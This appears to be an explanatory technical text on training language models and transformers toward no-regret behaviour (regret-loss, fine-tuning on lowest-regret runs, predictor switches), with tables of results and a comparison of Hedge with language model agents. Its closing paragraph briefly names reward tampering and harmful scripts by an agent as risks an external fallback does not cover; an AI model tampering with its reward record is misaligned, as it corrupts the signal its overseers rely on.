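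### Training on regret itself

Supervised training shows a model a situation together with the right answer. In a game against an unknown opponent, nobody can supply the right answer for a round in advance, because it depends on what the opponent is about to do. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) uses tasks whose optimal policy can be computed, and fine-tunes a model on demonstrations of that policy. Park and colleagues instead train without labels. They generate a random sequence of losses, let a network choose its probabilities in each round, and compute its regret at the end by comparing its loss with that of the best fixed action, which they find by adding up each action's losses. Regret changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, so ordinary training methods can adjust the weights to reduce it.

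Because a no-regret learner has to do well on every sequence, the regret-loss gives extra weight to those on which the network did badly. For $N$ sequences with regrets $R_1,\dots,R_N$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_j h(R_j)\,f(R_j,k)}{\sum_j f(R_j,k)}\right],$$

where $h$ turns a regret into a penalty and $f$ is a weight such as $R^k$. Suppose two sequences give regrets of 2 and 4, and the penalty is the regret itself. The loss is 3.33 for $k=1$ and 3.998 for $k=10$. As $k$ and $N$ grow, it approaches the penalty for the worst possible sequence.

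Park and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, the weights that minimize this loss have a worst-case regret close to the lowest the network's design allows. So if some weights would make the network a no-regret learner, minimizing the loss produces one. In practice, training may stop at worse weights.

For a network with a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions), they also prove that every optimal setting of the weights gives the same behaviour, a version of follow-the-regularized-leader, the family of algorithms that includes Hedge. That proof applies when each choice is a point in a ball. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* deals with choices that are probabilities over a menu of actions. It proves that at one setting of the weights the network computes exactly what Hedge computes,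 and that the regret-loss has zero slope there, so training that reached this point would stay there. It does not prove that training reaches it. In three runs from random starting weights, with three actions, 20 rounds and no examples of Hedge to learn from, the network's choices differed from the best-fitting version of Hedge by 2.7% of the probability on average.

The same work adds a loss for swap regret, which matters because low swap regret protects a learner from a planning opponent. The network has one Hedge-like component for each action, which recommends what to play in place of that action. Suppose A's component recommends A 90% of the time and B's recommends A 30% of the time. The network then plays A 75% of the time, the probability that these recommendations leave unchanged (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75). After 20 rounds of a weighted rock, paper, scissors, the most that a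 player using the network could have gained by swapping one action for another was about 0.063 per round. It was 0.062 for the classical algorithm and 0.111 for uniformly random play. Without a fixed rescaling of its learned weights, the network's figure was 0.097.

Park and colleagues also tested regret-trained transformers on the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. On the noisy alternating losses, a multi-layer transformer's regret grew with a fitted exponent of 0.55, compared with 1.96 for GPT-4. Against the opponent that punished the more likely action, the exponents were 0.03 for the transformer and 1.13 for GPT-4. But these transformers process lists of numbers and would be useless for anything else.

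### Fine-tuning on the best runs

A language model writes its reasoning and its choice as text, one sampled token at a time, which makes it hard to work out how a small change in the weights would affect regret. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, replace that calculation with selection. Their method, Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, repeats four steps:

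1. Give the model a scenario, such as a software company choosing between a subscription, a one-time price and a free basic version, and sample several complete runs.
2. Compute the regret of each run. The trainer generated the rewards, so it knows what every action would have earned, even if the model saw only its own rewards.
3. Keep the runs with the lowest regret.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce the text of those runs, including the reasoning.

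The method needs only text, so it works through the fine-tuning service for a closed model such as GPT-4o mini. Rewards are independent of the story, so the model can't infer the best option from its description.

If all the runs of a scenario face the same rewards, the best fixed action has the same total reward in each, so the run with the lowest regret is also the run with the highest reward. Selecting runs by regret therefore doesn't give the model a new kind of goal. In this respect the method is close to that of Schmied and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning with reward as the signal.

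A model trained to copy the best runs can learn to follow the leader cautiously, much as Hedge does, even when those runs were lucky. Suppose a game has nine rounds, and in each round a coin decides whether A or B is worth a point. With enough samples, the best run is one that happened to choose the eventual leader throughout. The model has no information about future rounds, so the closest it can come to imitating such runs is to choose A with the probability that A will finish ahead. That probability is 64% if A won the first round, and 94% if A leads by 4 to 1 after five. Park, Chen and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer attention network with unlimited samples and choices from a ball, imitating the best choice in hindsight again leads to follow-the-regularized-leader.

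The table gives results for three-action games in which the model was shown every action's reward. Gemma-2-9B was trained on 25 rounds and tested on 50, while GPT-4o mini was trained on 15 and tested on 25. The last column gives results for follow-the-regularized-leader, which received the rewards as plain numbers.

| Model | Rewards | Average regret, before → after | Highest regret in any run, before → after | Standard algorithm, average and highest |
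|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Gaussian | 20.6 → 20.5 | 137 → 93 | 28.0, 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Uniform | 28.5 → 12.1 | 227 → 122 | 38.9, 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Wave | 18.0 → 13.3 | 187 → 140 | 12.3, 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | Gaussian | 27.4 → 25.6 | 57 → 53 | 27.2, 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | Uniform | 22.3 → 17.1 | 71 → 40 | 24.2, 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | Wave | 11.2 → 9.8 | 41 → 40 | 11.3, 38 |

Training lowered every figure, though some only slightly. With uniform rewards, the trained Gemma had less than a third of the standard algorithm's average regret, but its worst run was more than twice as bad. Choosing between them by average regret would therefore mean picking the trained Gemma, which has no protection against a disastrous run.

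The bandit results are weaker. Regret was lower after training, but the difference in its distribution was not statistically significant for Gemma (p = 0.28), Qwen3-8B (p = 0.28) or GPT-4o mini (p = 0.089). The clearest change was in how GPT-4o mini explored. Before training it kept spreading its choices over all the options, and afterwards it tried them early and then narrowed its choices.

### A general disposition or a narrow skill

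If fine-tuning gave a model a general disposition to minimize regret, the effect should appear in unfamiliar tasks. It does carry over to tasks fairly similar to the training ones. Park, Chen and colleagues' models improved in longer games, with new reward patterns, with four or five options, and in scenarios written by a different language model. All of these tasks still involved repeated choices from a short list. The researchers left tool use, web browsing and software engineering to future work.

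In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what such training teaches. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on bandits with five options and 50 rounds, then tested them over 300 rounds. Some models learned from worked examples of UCB, and others learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on points, regret, or agreement with UCB's choice.

| 7B model, Gaussian rewards | Rounds in which it chose the best option | Runs in which it never chose the best option after round 150 |
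|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on regret | 81% | 6% |
| Trained to agree with UCB | 86% | 9% |
| UCB itself | 81% | 5% |
| Greedy | 72% | 25% |

With 64 runs per row, 9% is only six runs, but every trained version abandoned the best option more often than the untrained model. The version that beat its teacher used a different formula. UCB's exploration bonus for an option keeps growing while that option goes untried. With the constant of 0.5 used here, an option with two tries has a bonus of 0.70 in round 50 and 0.84 in round 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. The trained model's reasoning nearly always cited a bonus of $\sqrt{\ln(N+1)/N}$ times a constant, which depends only on the number of tries $N$. With the same constant, that bonus is 0.37 after two tries and stays there, so an option with two bad results may never be tried again. Chen and colleagues also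 found that the model didn't always follow even this formula, and that when it departed from it, it usually took the option with the best average.

A version trained on UCB examples with yes-or-no rewards failed in another way. Its training included no negative rewards, and when given them it made systematic arithmetic errors and then chose actions without using its own calculations. The evidence so far suggests that these models learn a skill that covers a family of similar games, with gaps that average regret doesn't reveal. The models tested were fairly small, though, and stronger ones may generalize better.

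### From predictor to regret minimizer

Mohri and colleagues start with a model that only predicts. A trading firm, for example, may have a model that predicts the next price movement and need a rule for acting on it. The "tokens" are the opponent's moves or the states of the market, and the firm supplies a payoff function $U(a,\theta)$, the value of action $a$ when the next token is $\theta$.

In the simplest case, the player guesses the next bit of a sequence and earns 1 point for each correct guess. If it always guesses the bit to which the model assigns the higher probability, an opponent can make every guess wrong, as with any other deterministic rule.

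A softened response avoids this by making better actions more probable without making them certain. If $U(a,\mu)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ under the prediction $\mu$, the player chooses $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{U(a,\mu)}{\eta}\right), \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a temperature, and a lower value means less randomness. Suppose the predictor just counts. After $n$ bits, of which $n_1$ were ones, it predicts that the next bit will be 1 with probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$. In a game of 100 rounds, the temperature is 0.1.

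| Bits so far | Ones and zeros | Predicted chance of a 1 | Probability of guessing 1 | Hedge learning rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 and 2 | 0.70 | 98% | 1.0 |
| 98 | 51 and 47 | 0.52 | 60% | 0.1 |

Ones lead by four in both rows. The counter divides this lead by $n+2$ and the response divides it by the temperature, so the result is exactly Hedge with a learning rate of $\sqrt{T}/(n+2)$. Mohri and colleagues' standard version of Hedge fixes the rate at $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.1 here, so the two versions agree closely only near the end of the game. The counting version's regret per round still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

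Many other predictors don't work. One that always gives a 1 a probability of one third leads the player to guess 0 about 97% of the time, and a sequence of nothing but ones ruins it. Mohri and colleagues repair any such predictor by adding a switch. After each round $s$, a program compares the average regret so far from responding to the original predictor, $\bar R_s$, with the average regret from responding to the counter, $\bar R_s^{\text{count}}$. It changes to the counter for good if

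$$\bar R_s \;\ge\; \bar R_s^{\text{count}} + \frac{\ln |A|}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{8(1+\alpha)\ln T}{s}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and a higher $\alpha$ makes false alarms rarer. Take 10,000 rounds, $\alpha=1$ and the predictor that always says one third. Against a sequence of ones, the program switches after 151 rounds and then guesses correctly almost every time, so its regret is about 0.015 per round. If a third of the bits really are ones, at random, the original predictor is right and the program has at most a 0.02% chance of ever switching. The repaired predictor therefore generates almost the same sequences as the original, and has low regret against everyone.

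This works if the predictor can read the whole history. A transformer can read only a limited number of recent tokens, and Mohri and colleagues prove that the repair is then sometimes impossible. For example, suppose a predictor sees only the last two bits. One source produces a 1 after 00 or 01 and a 0 after 11 or 10, which gives the repeating pattern 0011. Another source always does the opposite, which gives all zeros, all ones or strict alternation. If both begin with two random bits, every pair of bits is equally likely at any later time under either source, so the last two bits give no information about which source produced them. A predictor that predicts the first source perfectly gets every bit of the second one wrong. A third bit would help, because it would show whether the first source's rule had just held.

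In the theorem, the context is half the length of the game. For some predictor, every alternative predictor with the same context length either differs from it by more than 1/24, on a scale from 0 to 1, or has regret above 1/24 per round on some sequence. Adding $\Delta$ tokens of context can reduce regret to the order of $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Mohri and colleagues also prove that four additional layers are enough for a transformer to carry out the switch approximately. To test whether training could produce such a model, they trained small transformers that read up to 1,024 bits. They trained the first on sequences whose bits were ones a third of the time in the first half and two thirds of the time in the second. They trained another on sequences from the counter. They trained a robust version on the first transformer's sequences plus counter sequences on which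 that transformer had done badly. Its training ignored the part of each counter sequence before the first transformer started doing badly.

The robust version and the counter version had vanishing regret on all eight kinds of test sequence, including four that drifted periodically. On the original kind, the robust version kept the first transformer's regret of about −0.16 per round. That is nearly the best possible, since a predictor that knew the pattern would be right two thirds of the time and a fixed guess would be right half the time. The robust version's predictions for a single bit differed from those of two copies of the original by 0.02 and 0.03 on average. The two copies differed from each other by 0.016. These differences add up over whole sequences, so the robust version was much further from the original than the theorem's construction would be.

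### Where the goal is

If someone changes the payoff function to reward wrong guesses, the counter makes the same predictions, but the player built on it now avoids the more common bit. By the persistent-preference test, the counter alone has no goal, but the system that combines it with a payoff function and a response rule does. This suggests that the goal is in the wrapper, the small program around the predictor.

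The repaired predictor complicates this, because its switch also uses the payoff function. If every guess earned the same, regret would always be zero, and the predictor would go on giving a 1 a probability of one third through 10,000 ones in a row. Its forecasts therefore depend on the payoff function. In a transformer with the four extra layers, that dependence is inside the network, so someone who inspected only the wrapper would miss it. For guessing games with two possible states, Mohri and colleagues describe a version that needs no particular payoff function. It switches when regret is high for any of a finite set of test payoffs, so it can serve many goals without being committed to any of them.

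In the simple construction, the response rule is what separates an agent from a predictor, and adding it takes very little work. A developer who releases a good predictor because it has no goals has also released most of a regret minimizer. It therefore makes sense to judge the predictor together with whatever acts on its output. Even this combined system optimizes only one round at a time. A better predictor could detect an alternating opponent, but the response rule would still pick the action with the best payoff against the next token and ignore how that action affects later ones.

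### Hedge and a language model agent

A language model agent is a language model in a program that lets it act repeatedly, often with tools. It can match Hedge's regret in a test but differ from Hedge in every respect that matters for judging whether it is a goal-directed agent.

| | Hedge | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | One total per action | The text in its context, any notes or files it keeps, and whatever its weights retain from training |
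| Horizon | One round | Varies with the model, the prompt and the surrounding program, and can cover the whole game |
| Opponent | No representation | Can describe the opponent's strategy and predict its reactions |
| Action scope | A fixed menu | Whatever it can write, and whatever its tools do with that |
| Analyzability | A proven regret bound, and probabilities that anyone can compute in advance | Measured regret in the games tested, with no proof for others |

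Hedge's low regret comes from a known cause, so we can predict how Hedge will behave in games that nobody has tried. A language model's low regret could come from averaging past rewards, from recognizing the opponent's rule, or from a plan that happens to agree with the best fixed action so far. These causes would lead to different behaviour if the opponent changed or the model were told in the prompt which round was last. A language-model agent that drops old text when its context fills up may lose the evidence that its approach has stopped working, as the two-bit player did.

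A designer can recover part of the guarantee by putting Mohri and colleagues' switch outside the model. Suppose a separate program receives the reward every action would have earned and tracks what Hedge would have earned on the same rounds. The language model chooses the actions until it falls more than 100 points behind Hedge, and then the program switches to Hedge permanently. With 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and rewards between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret is at most 107, so the expected regret of the combination is at most 208, however the model works. The model can still do better than Hedge whenever it finds a pattern.

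This guarantee covers only reward, so it does not protect against harmful scripts or reward tampering. Preventing those requires controlling the model's tools and who can write to the reward record.
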